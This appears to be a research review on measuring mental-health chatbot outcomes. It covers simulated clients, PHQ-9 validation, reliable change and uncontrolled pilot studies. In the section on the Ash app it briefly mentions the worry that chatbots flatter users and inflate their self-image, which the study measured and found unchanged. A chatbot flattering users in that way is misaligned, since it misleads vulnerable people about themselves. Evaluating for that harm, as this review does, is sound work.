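*The Average Patient* also compared the models with people who were acting, using a study in which researchers told uninjured students to fake an injury for a tuition discount and fill in a questionnaire on post-traumatic symptoms. The fakers answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. For models playing injured students, this ratio was never above 0.37, which suggests that acting alone does not explain why their answers were less lifelike.

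Models' answers can also change without any conversation. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, had four models fill in the PHQ-8 28,800 times as people of various races, genders, incomes and relationship statuses. The scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points higher than those of comparable American adults, and at the models' default settings a third of the simulated people changed severity category between two runs of the same prompt. A before-and-after study could mistake such changes for an effect of the conversation. Qiu and colleagues reduced this risk by switching off random word selection during the tests, but this doesn't prevent the shifts caused by adding the chat to the input.

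### Profiles made from real people's answers

Questionnaires are more useful as an input to a simulated client than as an output. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used data from 2,090 people in Germany, some with major depression and some without, including scores on the Beck Depression Inventory and the Hamilton scales for depression and anxiety. A program turned the scores into plain sentences and added facts such as age, education and the length of the illness. One model then played the client and another the therapist, both given this text. Seven models, all running on the researchers' own computers to protect the data, produced 2,090 conversations each.

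To see what the questionnaires contributed, the researchers also generated conversations without them. Two psychotherapists scored five conversations per model from each set without knowing which set they came from. The simulated therapists scored higher with questionnaires for six of the seven models. The simulated clients scored about the same, except for one model's client, whose score fell from 7.3 to 5.9 out of 8.

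The scoring rewarded short answers, pauses, plain language and taking part in the end of the session. A client with severe insomnia and one who sleeps well could both get full marks, so the test could not detect whether a client resembled the person whose questionnaire answers it was based on. The result therefore doesn't show that the questionnaires failed to shape the clients.

*The Average Patient* gave models real people's PHQ-9 answers as private background and then interviewed the models with a fixed script. Another model rated the symptoms from the transcripts. Its ratings correlated fairly well with the original answers (0.70 to 0.83), and the interviews recovered half to two thirds of the variation between the real people.

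Weaker checks are more common. In Huang and colleagues' TherapyGym, a person matched each of 40 simulated conversations to the correct profile out of ten. This shows that the model stuck to its profiles, but it could do so without resembling a real patient. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts interviewed two versions of each of 30 simulated patients. They preferred the versions with richer profiles on all eight qualities they rated, but had no real patients for comparison.

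### Conversations compared with human ones

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated clients with people in conversations about depression, using seven language models and two published simulation methods. The people wrote 18 words per message on average, and the simulated clients wrote 64 to 319, depending on the set-up. Throughout the first 16 messages, over 40% of the people were still describing their problem repetitively and with little reflection. The simulated clients began to move on at about the third message, and many had turned positive by the fourth.

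The human conversations came from actors and crowd workers, because records of real therapy are private. The simulated clients talked with a language model as counsellor, which could account for some of the difference, although a second counsellor model gave similar results. Twenty mental health professionals judged which of two simulated clients was more lifelike and agreed with the benchmark on 92% of pairs. The clients in each pair were at least four places apart in a ranking of 14, so agreement on more closely ranked clients was not tested.

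*Feel the Difference?* (2025) found that real CBT sessions varied more emotionally than generated ones, and that the course of emotions in the two matched poorly. If a simulated client cheers up by its fourth message whichever chatbot it is talking to, a questionnaire at the end will show an improvement that the chatbot did little to cause.

### Finding faults

Simulated clients are good for finding a chatbot's faults, because the chatbot's messages are genuine even when the client is invented. For example, a chatbot that recommends an evening nap to a simulated client who can barely get out of bed could give the same advice to a person. Simulations are much worse for showing how often such faults would occur, because that depends on what real users say.

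Simulated clients also allow testing on a much larger scale than a clinic could manage. Vu and colleagues needed about three minutes to generate a typical conversation, and nobody was at risk. A developer can create hundreds of clients with rare problems, such as becoming suicidal halfway through a session, and rerun the tests after every update. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes automated risk testing of this kind, using simulated patients whose beliefs and feelings change as they talk.

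Simulated clients need to make the test hard enough to separate good chatbots from bad ones. In *The Average Patient*, a program assessed symptoms in interviews with simulated patients. When the patients had only a severity label, they reported almost every symptom, so the program did no better than one that marks every symptom as present. When the patients had profiles from real people, who lack some symptoms, the program was correct on 96–98% of symptoms, compared with 81% for the one that marks them all. A deliberately bad chatbot such as MINA is another useful check, because if simulated clients can't distinguish it from a good one, tests with them reveal little about other chatbots.

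Simulations are most needed for testing how chatbots handle crises, where clients who disclose too readily are a particular problem. A chatbot that responds well when a simulated client announces a plan to die may still miss a real person who only hints at one. Zhu and colleagues' ordinary simulated clients revealed up to 20% of their hidden motives, worries and plans within a few messages, much faster than real smokers did. *PatientAct* (2026) likewise identifies the pacing of disclosure and resistance to the therapist as the main weaknesses of existing simulated clients.

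## What a validated questionnaire measures and how to read a change in score

A real user's PHQ-9 score is their own account of the last two weeks, whereas a simulated client's score is a language model's guess at what a person would answer. Researchers have tested how far they can rely on people's own accounts, and they call a questionnaire validated when those tests have gone well. "Validated" covers several separate findings, and a questionnaire can do well on one test and badly on another.

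### Nine questions about two weeks

Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested the questionnaire on 6,000 patients, half of them at primary care clinics and half at obstetrics and gynaecology clinics. Its nine questions match the nine symptoms that the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses lists for major depression:

- little interest or pleasure in doing things
- feeling down or hopeless
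- sleeping badly or too much
- tiredness
- poor appetite or overeating
- feeling like a failure
- trouble concentrating
- moving noticeably slowly or restlessly
- thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead

People indicate how often each of nine problems has bothered them over the last two weeks. "Not at all" gives 0 points, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, so the total lies between 0 and 27. A separate question about how difficult the problems have made work, home life and getting along with people does not count towards the total.

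PHQ-9 totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Kroenke and colleagues chose these numbers partly because clinicians can easily remember them. Using other cut-offs did not noticeably change how closely the severity levels matched other measures of health. A drop from 10 to 9 therefore moves someone from "moderate" to "mild" without crossing any natural boundary.

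The PHQ-9 covers symptoms over the past two weeks, so it suits studies lasting several weeks better than single chats. In a six-week study, the final form covers weeks five and six, by which time any benefit should have appeared.

### How researchers test a questionnaire

Internal consistency is the degree to which answers to the different questions rise and fall together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a questionnaire with *k* questions,

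alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the answers / variance of the total)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the nine answers had nothing to do with one another, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the nine variances, and alpha would be 0. If they always moved together by the same amount, alpha would be 1. Kroenke and colleagues found an alpha of 0.89 in primary care and 0.86 in obstetrics and gynaecology. With nine questions, 0.89 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.47 between any two of them. But alpha doesn't reveal what the questions have in common. Nine versions of "are you tired?" would have an alpha near 1 and would be a poor measure of depression.

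A good questionnaire should also give about the same score twice if the person's condition has not changed. A mental health professional phoned 580 of the primary care patients within 48 hours after they filled in the form and asked the nine questions again, without knowing the earlier answers. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84, and their averages were almost identical (5.08 and 5.03). Switching from a form to a phone call may have lowered the correlation, and patients remembering their earlier answers may have raised it.

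The same professionals also interviewed the patients to diagnose depression, which allowed Kroenke and colleagues to check the scores against a clinical judgment.

| PHQ-9 score | Major depression | Other depressive disorder | No depressive disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1 | 8 | 348 |
| 5–9 | 4 | 23 | 93 |
| 10–14 | 8 | 17 | 23 |
| 15–19 | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| 20–27 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| All patients | 41 | 65 | 474 |

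Of the 41 patients with major depression, 36 scored 10 or more, a sensitivity of 88%. Of the 539 without it, 472 scored below 10, a specificity of 88%. These are good figures, but only about a third of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more had major depression, because it was uncommon in these clinics (7% of patients). A chatbot study that recruits people with scores of 10 or more through online advertisements may likewise include many who would not receive a diagnosis.

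A questionnaire's measured accuracy also depends on the interview it is compared with. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. In studies where trained clinicians used their own judgment in the interview, a cut-off of 10 had a sensitivity and a specificity of 85%. In studies with fully scripted interviews that laypeople can conduct, sensitivity was only 64%, while specificity was 88%. The questionnaire was the same, so much of the gap in sensitivity probably comes from the interviews.

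A measure of depression should agree closely with measures of mental health, which Arnaout and colleagues call convergent validity, and less closely with measures of other things, which they call discriminant validity. The PHQ-9 does reasonably well on both. In Kroenke and colleagues' study, its correlation was 0.73 with a short scale of mental health, 0.37 with physical functioning and 0.33 with bodily pain, ignoring the direction of the scales.

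Sensitivity to change is the most important property for a chatbot study, but Kroenke and colleagues had no evidence on it because they measured patients only once. *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes with the patient health questionnaire-9* (2004) examined it in 434 patients, on average 71 years old, who were receiving treatment in a trial. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) gives more detailed figures, using data from two British trials of treatments for depression. One of them, PANDA, compared an antidepressant with a placebo. Its patients filled in the PHQ-9 again two weeks after the start and reported how they felt compared with the last time.

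| How the patient felt | Patients | Average fall in PHQ-9 score |
|---|---|---|
| A lot better | 35 | 6.51 |
| Slightly better | 164 | 3.57 |
| About the same | 291 | 0.95 |
| Slightly worse | 63 | −0.19 (a rise) |
| A lot worse | 15 | −5.60 (a rise) |

The scores changed in the expected order, although the difference between "about the same" and "slightly worse" was small. Agreement may be overstated because each person gave both answers on the same occasion, and someone having a good morning could answer both more positively.

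### Questionnaires for anxiety, well-being, mood and loneliness

A chatbot might affect more than depression, so the table covers five other instruments. The WHO-5 is the World Health Organization's well-being index, the PANAS is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, and the WAI-SR is the short revised form of the Working Alliance Inventory.

| | Content | Range | Period covered | Use in a chatbot study |
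|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety, such as feeling nervous or on edge | 0–21, higher is worse | Last two weeks | Users with anxiety, over several weeks |
| WHO-5 | Five positive statements, for example about feeling cheerful or rested | 0–100, higher is better | Last two weeks | Users who are mostly well |
| PANAS | Ten words for pleasant feelings and ten for unpleasant ones | 10–50 for each set | Chosen by the researcher, from "right now" to "in general" | Before and after a single session |
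| UCLA Loneliness Scale | 20 questions on how often people feel, for example, left out | 20–80, higher is lonelier | No fixed period | Companion chatbots, over months |
| WAI-SR | 12 statements about the bond with a therapist and agreement on goals and tasks | 12–60, or an average of 1–5; higher is stronger | The treatment so far | After several sessions, alongside a symptom scale |

The GAD-7 is laid out like the PHQ-9 and has similar evidence behind it. *Engagement Patterns and Clinical Outcomes Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a 2026 study of a digital peer-support service, cites an alpha of 0.92 and a retest reliability of 0.83. According to *Patient-Provider Matching, Engagement, and Outcomes of a Digital Mental Health Treatment Platform*, also from 2026, a cut-off of 10 had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 82%.

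Someone who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 3 cannot improve by more than 3 points, however much the chatbot helps. The WHO-5 leaves more room for improvement because a person without symptoms of depression can still feel cheerful more often. The PANAS responds to changes within an hour, so it suits single-session studies such as that of HealMe.

### What users feel and what they think of the chatbot

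The PHQ-9, GAD-7, WHO-5, PANAS and loneliness scale measure the user's state, while other scales measure the user's opinion of the product. The best known of these other scales is the System Usability Scale, which has ten statements on matters such as ease of use and gives a score from 0 to 100. A chatbot could score very high on it without changing anyone's depression.

The WAI-SR measures a relationship, and it is easy to mistake for a measure of recovery. Its developers wrote it for human therapy, and researchers adapt it by replacing the therapist with the chatbot. A strong bond may help to explain why someone recovers, but a lonely user could grow very attached to a chatbot and remain just as depressed.

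Jabir, Martinengo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, reviewed 32 studies of mental health chatbots found in an April 2021 search. They counted 203 outcome measures, of which 123 covered clinical outcomes and 75 covered users' experience. The user experience measures include records of use, such as total time spent in the app. About three quarters of the 203 measures appeared in only one study.

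The studies cited no evidence of validity for 107 of the measures, 95 of which researchers had created or adapted for their own study. Studies cited some evidence for 67% of the clinical measures but only 16% of the user-experience measures. Even among measures with other support, studies cited evidence of sensitivity to change for only eight. Jabir and colleagues point out that a missing citation does not prove that the evidence is missing. For example, a study that used the PHQ-9 without citing a validation paper would count against the PHQ-9 in this tally.

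Studies used five self-report measures on average, and one used 16. The more measures a study uses, the more likely it is to find an improvement by luck. If a chatbot has no effect and researchers test 16 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Real outcomes overlap, so the true risk is lower, but researchers should still name their main outcome before collecting data.

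Users' good opinions of a chatbot might be a sign of clinical benefit, but the evidence is limited and mixed. Eight of the 32 studies compared user experience with clinical outcomes. Four found that users with better experiences also had better outcomes, three found no association, and one found an association for only some outcomes.

Jabir and colleagues found no agreed core outcome set for chatbots, meaning a short list of measures that every study in a field would include. They call for one and suggest choosing it through a Delphi study, in which experts vote in several rounds. They also recommend that studies include at least the System Usability Scale or another validated usability questionnaire. That would make products easier to compare, but to judge whether chatbots help users, it matters more that studies agree on a symptom scale and when to measure symptoms.

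### Reliable change in one person

The man who lost his job had a PHQ-9 score of 16 when he started using the chatbot and 11 six weeks later. To judge whether those 5 points could be measurement error, a researcher needs the standard deviation (SD) of the scores and the questionnaire's reliability, *r*. The typical error in a single score is

SD × √(1 − r)

With a standard deviation of 6 and Kroenke and colleagues' retest correlation of 0.84, the standard error of measurement is 6 × √(1 − 0.84) = 2.4 points. A standard deviation of 6 is realistic, since it was about 5.8 among the 580 patients whom the professionals phoned (calculated from the averages in Kroenke and colleagues' paper) and 5.8 and 5.7 in the two British trials.

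A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in the difference is larger:

2.4 × √2 = 3.4 points

If a person's condition has not changed, 95% of differences will fall within 1.96 times this figure, or about 6.7 points in either direction. Because PHQ-9 totals are whole numbers, a person's score must change by at least 7 points before the change counts as reliable.

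The man's 5-point fall doesn't meet this standard. Someone whose condition had not changed would show a difference of at least 5 points, up or down, about one time in seven. His improvement may well be real, but these two scores are not enough to be confident of it. A third score near 11 two weeks later would strengthen the evidence.

This calculation is the reliable change index, which Bauer-Staeb and colleagues credit to Jacobson and Truax. They report that the English health service's talking therapy programme uses 6 points for the PHQ-9 and 4 for the GAD-7. These lower thresholds are what the formula gives with alpha instead of the retest correlation:

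| | Standard deviation | With alpha | With retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 6 | 5.5, so 6 points | 6.7, so 7 points |
| GAD-7 | 5 | 3.9, so 4 points | 5.7, so 6 points |

Alpha comes from answers given on one occasion, so it doesn't measure how much a person's score drifts from day to day. Retest reliability is more relevant for a change over six weeks. Choosing between the two makes little difference for the PHQ-9, but a study that counts a 4-point improvement on the GAD-7 as reliable will report more improvers than one that requires 6 points.

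Reliable change is also different from crossing a cut-off. A person who goes from 24 to 14 has improved reliably but still has moderate depression. A person who goes from 10 to 9 has crossed a cut-off, but the change could easily be noise. According to *Incentives in Healthcare Systems*, an advantage of reliable change is that it recognises progress in people who remain unwell. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies manual* (2018) lists clinical cut-offs and a reliable change index, and a careful chatbot study would report both.

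### The smallest change that matters

A real change in score can still be too small to matter to the patient. The smallest change that does matter is called the minimal important difference, and researchers usually estimate it by comparing changes in score with patients' own reports of feeling better.

The usual threshold for a meaningful change on the PHQ-9 is 5 points. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, a Swedish trial, cites this figure as a suggested threshold, and both 2026 studies of digital services use it. But estimates of the threshold based on patients' reports vary widely.

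Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, followed 400 patients in British primary care, who filled in the PHQ-9 four times at two-week intervals. Patients with moderate symptoms who reported feeling better had improved by 21% on average. For this group, a change of about 1.7 points best separated "better" from "the same". Kounali and colleagues suggest a change of 20% of the starting score as a guide for people with moderately severe symptoms.

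Bauer-Staeb and colleagues defined the threshold differently, as the fall at which a patient has an even chance of reporting that they feel better. The threshold averaged 3.7 points but depended heavily on the starting score. Patients who started at 10 needed a fall of 3 points, those at 16 needed 5, those at 20 needed 8 and those at 27 needed 14. Even with this adjustment, the threshold did not match patients' own reports 28% of the time.

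These standards give different verdicts on the man's fall from 16 to 11.

| Standard | Fall needed from 16 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the starting score (Kounali and colleagues) | 4 | Yes |
| Even chance of feeling better (Bauer-Staeb and colleagues) | 5 | Yes |
| Usual minimal important difference | 5 | Yes |
| Reliable change in English services | 6 | No |
| Reliable change from the retest correlation | 7 | No |
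| Half the starting score and a total below 10 (Kroenke and colleagues' provisional suggestion) | 8 | No |

A change of 5 points is therefore large enough to matter to him but too small to rule out measurement error. This makes it hard to judge whether one person has changed, but it is less of a problem for groups, because measurement errors largely cancel out when researchers average many scores.

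### Reading a difference between groups

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group, and the average PHQ-9 score at the end is 11 in the chatbot group and 13 in the control group. If the standard deviation is 6, the standard error of the difference, which is how much it typically varies by chance, is 6 × √(2/100), or about 0.85 points. The 2-point difference is more than twice that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 25 people per group, the standard error would be 1.7 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

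The minimal important difference of 5 points applies to one person's change over time, whereas the 2 points are a difference between averages. The chatbot's effect could therefore matter even though 2 is less than 5. Everyone may have improved by 2 points more than they would have without the chatbot, or a fifth of users may have improved by 10 points more and the rest gained nothing.

Even a benefit spread evenly across users can move many people across a cut-off. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6, about 40% of the chatbot group would end below 10, compared with 28% of the control group. Those 12 extra people in every hundred could make a cheap program with many users worthwhile. In PANDA, scores also fell about 2 points more on average among people who felt slightly better than among those who felt the same (2.6, 2.3 and 1.9 at the three follow-ups).

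The same difference may mean much less to people with mild symptoms. Kounali and colleagues found that patients with low scores had trouble distinguishing "better" from "the same", and concluded that such patients are unlikely to notice a benefit even if the treatment works as well for them as for others. A 2-point average can also hide harm if some users improve a great deal while others deteriorate. To show this, studies can report the share of each group with reliable improvement and the share with reliable deterioration, alongside the averages.

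Some researchers use a stricter test for a whole group. *An evaluation of large group cognitive behaviour therapy with mindfulness (CBTm) classes* describes a standard for depression that requires an average PHQ-9 score below 10 at the end, an improvement at least as large as the minimal important difference, and an effect size of at least 0.5. The chatbot group in the example would fail because it ends at an average of 11. The standard is reasonable for claiming that a treatment brings the typical patient back to health, but too strict for deciding whether a treatment is better than nothing.

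### Objections to questionnaires

The PHQ-9 is often criticized for relying on self-report, since some people forget, exaggerate or play down their symptoms. Clinicians also learn about experiences such as hopelessness and loss of interest mainly by asking, though they can add their own observations, for example of slow speech. Their assessments take time. The Hamilton scale, the long-standing standard in drug trials, can take a trained clinician 15 to 30 minutes per patient. Chatbot researchers could have clinicians who don't know who used the chatbot interview a random part of the sample, and compare the results with the questionnaires.

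Users may also want to please the researchers. After six weeks with a friendly chatbot, someone might report a symptom on "several days" rather than "more than half the days" out of goodwill. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because users know whether they had a chatbot. The bias is probably smaller for questions about sleep and appetite than for a question about whether the program helped. Giving the control group another program also reduces the bias, since both groups may then feel grateful.

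Filling in the same form repeatedly may lower scores by itself. Kounali and colleagues found that scores fell even among patients who reported feeling the same, which they describe as not well understood. In Bauer-Staeb and colleagues' data, the fall in this group was largest at the start. Patients in PANDA who felt the same improved by 0.95 points at the first follow-up, then by 0.42 and 0.22. In the other trial, whose patients had depression that had not responded to medication, the figures were 2.19, 0.61 and 0.52, followed by a slight rise. Repetition could explain this pattern, but so could the natural recovery of people who join a trial at their worst. Comparison with a control group that fills in the same forms on the same dates accounts for both.

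Translation can change what a score means, though some translated versions have good evidence behind them. *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Psychological Health in Patients with Myasthenia Gravis* cites a test of the Chinese PHQ-9 with 1,954 patients, which found an alpha of 0.80, a retest reliability of 0.87, a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 94%. *Profiles of depression in a treatment‐seeking Hispanic population* reports that studies of the English and Spanish versions among Hispanic Americans support a single underlying factor in both languages. Negeri and colleagues had 100 studies, but these were still too few to compare accuracy across languages.

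*Factorial validity of the Twi versions of five measures of mental health*, a study from Ghana, reports disagreement over whether the questions measure one thing or two. In several studies, physical symptoms such as poor sleep and tiredness formed one group, and low mood and related thoughts formed another. If there are two, the total can hide which one changed. A chatbot that teaches good sleep habits might lower the sleep and tiredness answers by 2 points each, and so the total by 4, without changing hopelessness. That is a real benefit, but narrower than "reduces depression" suggests. A small table of the average change for each question would show this.

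Kroenke and colleagues designed the PHQ-9 to detect depression and grade its severity, but chatbot researchers use it to measure change. The PANDA results support this use. Negeri and colleagues' 85% figures don't, because they are about detection. Their analysis also excluded people recruited because they already had symptoms of depression, who are the main subjects of treatment studies. Kounali and colleagues also cite their earlier pooled analysis of eight scales for depression and quality of life, which found little difference in how well the scales captured change from treatment.

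The objection is stronger when users are healthy at the start. Jabir and colleagues reviewed 32 studies, and in 23 of them the participants were healthy adults. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues found that patients with minimal symptoms had an even chance of feeling better without any change in score, and they suggest the questionnaires may not be sensitive enough at low scores. If a study of healthy students finds no change in PHQ-9 scores, the chatbot may be ineffective or the scale may be the wrong one to use.

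### When a chatbot asks the questions

A chatbot can also administer the questionnaire. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot*, built a voice chatbot on GPT-4o that talks with the user for up to 20 turns and then works through the PHQ-9. If an answer is vague, such as "maybe sometimes?", HopeBot asks a follow-up question with the standard options. At the end, it gives a total score, a severity level and suggestions for support.

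Guo and colleagues had 132 adults in Britain and China fill in the ordinary PHQ-9 online and then answer it again with HopeBot. The two scores were identical for 59 people (45%) and differed by 1.33 points on average, regardless of direction. The intraclass correlation, a reliability coefficient for repeated measurements, was 0.91. The version they used ignores any constant gap between two sets of scores, but this made little difference here because the two average scores were only 0.05 points apart.

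This agreement is higher than the 0.84 that Kroenke and colleagues found when professionals repeated the questions by phone. That is probably because participants answered both versions in one session and could remember what they had ticked, rather than because HopeBot is more consistent with the form than trained professionals were. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this memory problem. Everyone also filled in the ordinary form first. Having half the participants start with HopeBot and leaving a day or two between the versions would give a fairer estimate.

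Although the differences were small, 37 people (28%) ended up at a different severity level. This has more to do with the levels than with HopeBot, because each level is only about five points wide. Among people whose score changed, the average change was 2.4 points, so about half of them crossed a boundary. Counting how many users move from "moderate" to "mild" is therefore a noisy way to report a chatbot's effect.

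Of the 75 participants who explained which result they trusted more, 53 chose HopeBot's, often because its explanations and examples had helped them understand the questions. Some of those who preferred the form felt that HopeBot's prompts had made them overthink. The study did not include a clinical interview, so these preferences can't establish which score was more accurate. If explanations change people's answers, the evidence supporting the ordinary PHQ-9 applies only partly to the spoken version.

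In Jabir and colleagues' review, the chatbot itself collected about a tenth of the outcomes, and the reviewers favour more of this because it spares participants extra forms. That is a good reason to have a chatbot track a user's symptoms between sessions. It creates a problem in a test of whether the chatbot works, because users would be reporting their recovery to the program that is supposed to have caused it, while the control group answered some other way. Researchers can avoid this by giving both groups the same ordinary form, outside the chatbot, at the same times.

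## Before-and-after studies without a control group

The easiest way to use a questionnaire is to give it to users when they start with a chatbot and again some weeks later. The app can send both forms itself, and no one has to be put on a waiting list. Researchers still report an effect size, but here it is the average change within one group divided by the standard deviation of the starting scores. It therefore includes the effect of everything that influenced users' answers in the meantime, not only the chatbot.

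### Two weeks of paid use

Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tested an early chatbot from their employer, Spring Health. The chatbot runs on a large language model and offers emotional support, help with goals and short coping exercises, but no structured course of treatment.

The researchers recruited through an online panel of people who give feedback on apps. Of 3,406 who completed the screening, 184 were eligible and 125 took part. All had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. The researchers excluded anyone who was in psychotherapy, had a serious mental illness or had thought about self-harm in the past two weeks.

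Participants received $50 for each of two weeks in which they used the chatbot for an hour. Payments for surveys and interviews brought the maximum to $275. The median user spent 142 minutes with the chatbot, and 95% of participants were still in the study at the end. The researchers revised the chatbot twice during the study, so the results average over three versions.

The PHQ-8 analysis included only the 96 people whose starting PHQ-8 score was 5 or more, and the GAD-7 analysis included only the 107 whose starting GAD-7 score was 5 or more. The other analyses covered the 116 people who met at least one of these criteria.

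| | Start | Two weeks later | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-8) | 10.14 | 8.84 | −0.32 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 10.38 | 9.18 | −0.32 |
| Psychological distress (K6) | 7.38 | 6.59 | −0.21 |
| Well-being (WHO-5, scored 0–25) | 9.43 | 10.26 | 0.19 |
| Loneliness (three questions) | 2.30 | 2.15 | −0.11 |

All the changes except the one in loneliness were statistically significant. People who started with worse symptoms improved more. The researchers' model predicts an effect of −0.29 for someone who starts at 10 on the PHQ-8, −0.84 at 15 and −1.12 at 17.5. Graupensperger and colleagues advise caution about the highest scores, which few participants had, but see the pattern as a sign that the chatbot could do more for people with more severe symptoms.

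Only about 40% of users agreed that the replies helped their mental health, and fewer than half said they liked using the app. Many complained that it kept asking the same questions.

### Why scores fall without treatment

People often sign up after an unusually bad fortnight. The next fortnight will probably be more ordinary, so their symptom scores fall. This is regression to the mean, and measurement error makes it stronger. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents.

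If the average and spread of scores in a population stay the same, the expected second score is

M + r × (first score − M)

where M is the population's average and *r* is the correlation between two scores from the same people. Karin, Crane and colleagues (2021), in *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy*, give a usable value for *r*. At an Australian online therapy service, the agreement between users' PHQ-9 scores at assessment and at the start of treatment was 0.72. If M is 8, a person who signs up with a score of 14 can expect 8 + 0.72 × 6, or about 12.3, the next time. That is a fall of 1.7 points before any treatment.

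By the formula, each extra point at the start adds 1 − *r* points to the expected fall. The Australian service's *r* for the GAD-7 was 0.74, so the expected extra fall is 0.26 points. In the Spring Health pilot, each extra point of anxiety at the start went with an extra fall of 0.27. Regression to the mean could therefore account for nearly all of the link between severity and improvement in anxiety. The link was steeper for depression, at 0.45 to 0.64 depending on which published figures one uses, against an expected 0.28. That may be more than regression to the mean would produce, but the estimate is imprecise.

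Regression to the mean is larger when researchers follow up only a subgroup chosen by its starting scores (*Regression to the mean*, 2005). Spring Health first screened people with a separate form, which should have removed some of the effect. Dropping the 29 people with PHQ-8 scores below 5 from the depression analysis probably brought some of it back, because those people had little room to improve and plenty of room to get worse.

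Depression can also remit without treatment, though slowly. *Estimating remission from untreated major depression* (2013) pooled 19 studies and estimated that 23% of untreated cases in primary care remit within three months, 32% within six and 53% within a year. At a steady rate, 23% in three months is about 4% in two weeks. Natural recovery therefore explains little of the pilot's result, but it could explain much of the improvement in a study that lasts several months. *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety* reports a similar figure, with 54% recovering within a year without specific treatment.

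People may also score worse on the first questionnaire because of "initial elevation", which *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes as a tendency to report worse states early in a study than later, for no apparent reason. Several studies have found this tendency, although some evidence goes against it.

Control groups show the combined effect of these causes. Tong, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, pooled the control groups from 107 trials of digital treatments for depression. Within eight weeks, depression scores in these groups had fallen by an average effect size of 0.36, and by 0.23 in groups on a waiting list. The effect size was 0.12 for groups with mild symptoms at the start, 0.32 for moderate symptoms and 0.57 for severe symptoms.

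The Spring Health participants in the depression analysis started just inside the moderate range and improved by 0.32, the same as the moderate control groups. The chatbot may still have helped a little, since its users improved that much in two weeks, while some control groups had up to eight weeks. But Graupensperger and colleagues cite Tong and colleagues' analysis to support a stronger claim that the improvement appears larger than usual on waiting lists, especially for people with severe symptoms. The average improvement of 0.32 was only slightly larger than the waiting lists' 0.23, which is well within the margin of error (0.11 to 0.52).

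The comparison for severe symptoms is even less reliable. Tong and colleagues classified whole groups by severity, whereas a pilot participant with a score of 17.5 was an outlier in a group that averaged about 10. When measured again, the scores of such outliers usually drop more than those of people in a group where everyone scores high.

### Four weeks of ordinary use

Payment was one way the Spring Health pilot differed from real life. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, studied people who had chosen to use Ash, a mental health app from Slingshot AI. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot, a third received a stipend from it for the research, and the fourth lists it among his sources of funding or pay.

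The study covers 1,284 people who joined between January and June 2026 and filled in an optional in-app questionnaire at the start and in week four. The questionnaire asked about daily life instead of symptoms, with one question per topic. It also asked how far users agreed that they had special abilities that others lack, to check whether Ash was inflating their self-image, a known worry with chatbots that flatter people.

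| | Scale | Start | Week 4 | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0–10 | 4.96 | 5.46 | 0.20 |
| Satisfaction with relationships | 1–9 | 4.50 | 5.03 | 0.25 |
| Sleep quality | 0–10 | 4.38 | 5.02 | 0.26 |
| Days out of the house in the past week | 0–7 | 4.83 | 5.10 | 0.14 |
| Working with Ash towards agreed goals | 1–5 | 3.38 | 3.64 | 0.20 |
| Inflated self-perception | 1–4 | 2.19 | 2.18 | −0.02 |

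Everything improved except inflated self-perception, which stayed the same. Users evidently did not just give rosier answers to every question, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. People download a mental health app because they sleep badly or feel unhappy, and the group's life satisfaction was well below the international average of 6.7. There is no reason to expect their self-perception scores to fall toward the average, since feeling unusually gifted is not why people download the app. Single questions are also noisier than full scales, which makes regression to the mean stronger.

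The unchanged average is mildly reassuring about the risk. But a few users' beliefs could have become grandiose without changing the average, and Van Swearingen and colleagues don't report how many scores rose. The change of season may explain the increase in days out of the house, which they cite against the fear that chatbots isolate people. For users in the northern hemisphere who joined between January and June, the second questionnaire usually came in warmer weather.

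Van Swearingen and colleagues also tested whether heavier users improved more. Among people with the same starting score, those who used Ash on more days had better scores in week four on all four measures of daily life. Ten more days of use predicted a life satisfaction score 0.27 points higher on a scale of 0 to 10. More sessions and more total time also predicted better scores, but more messages did not. Each significant measure of use explained only about 1% of the variation that starting scores left unexplained.

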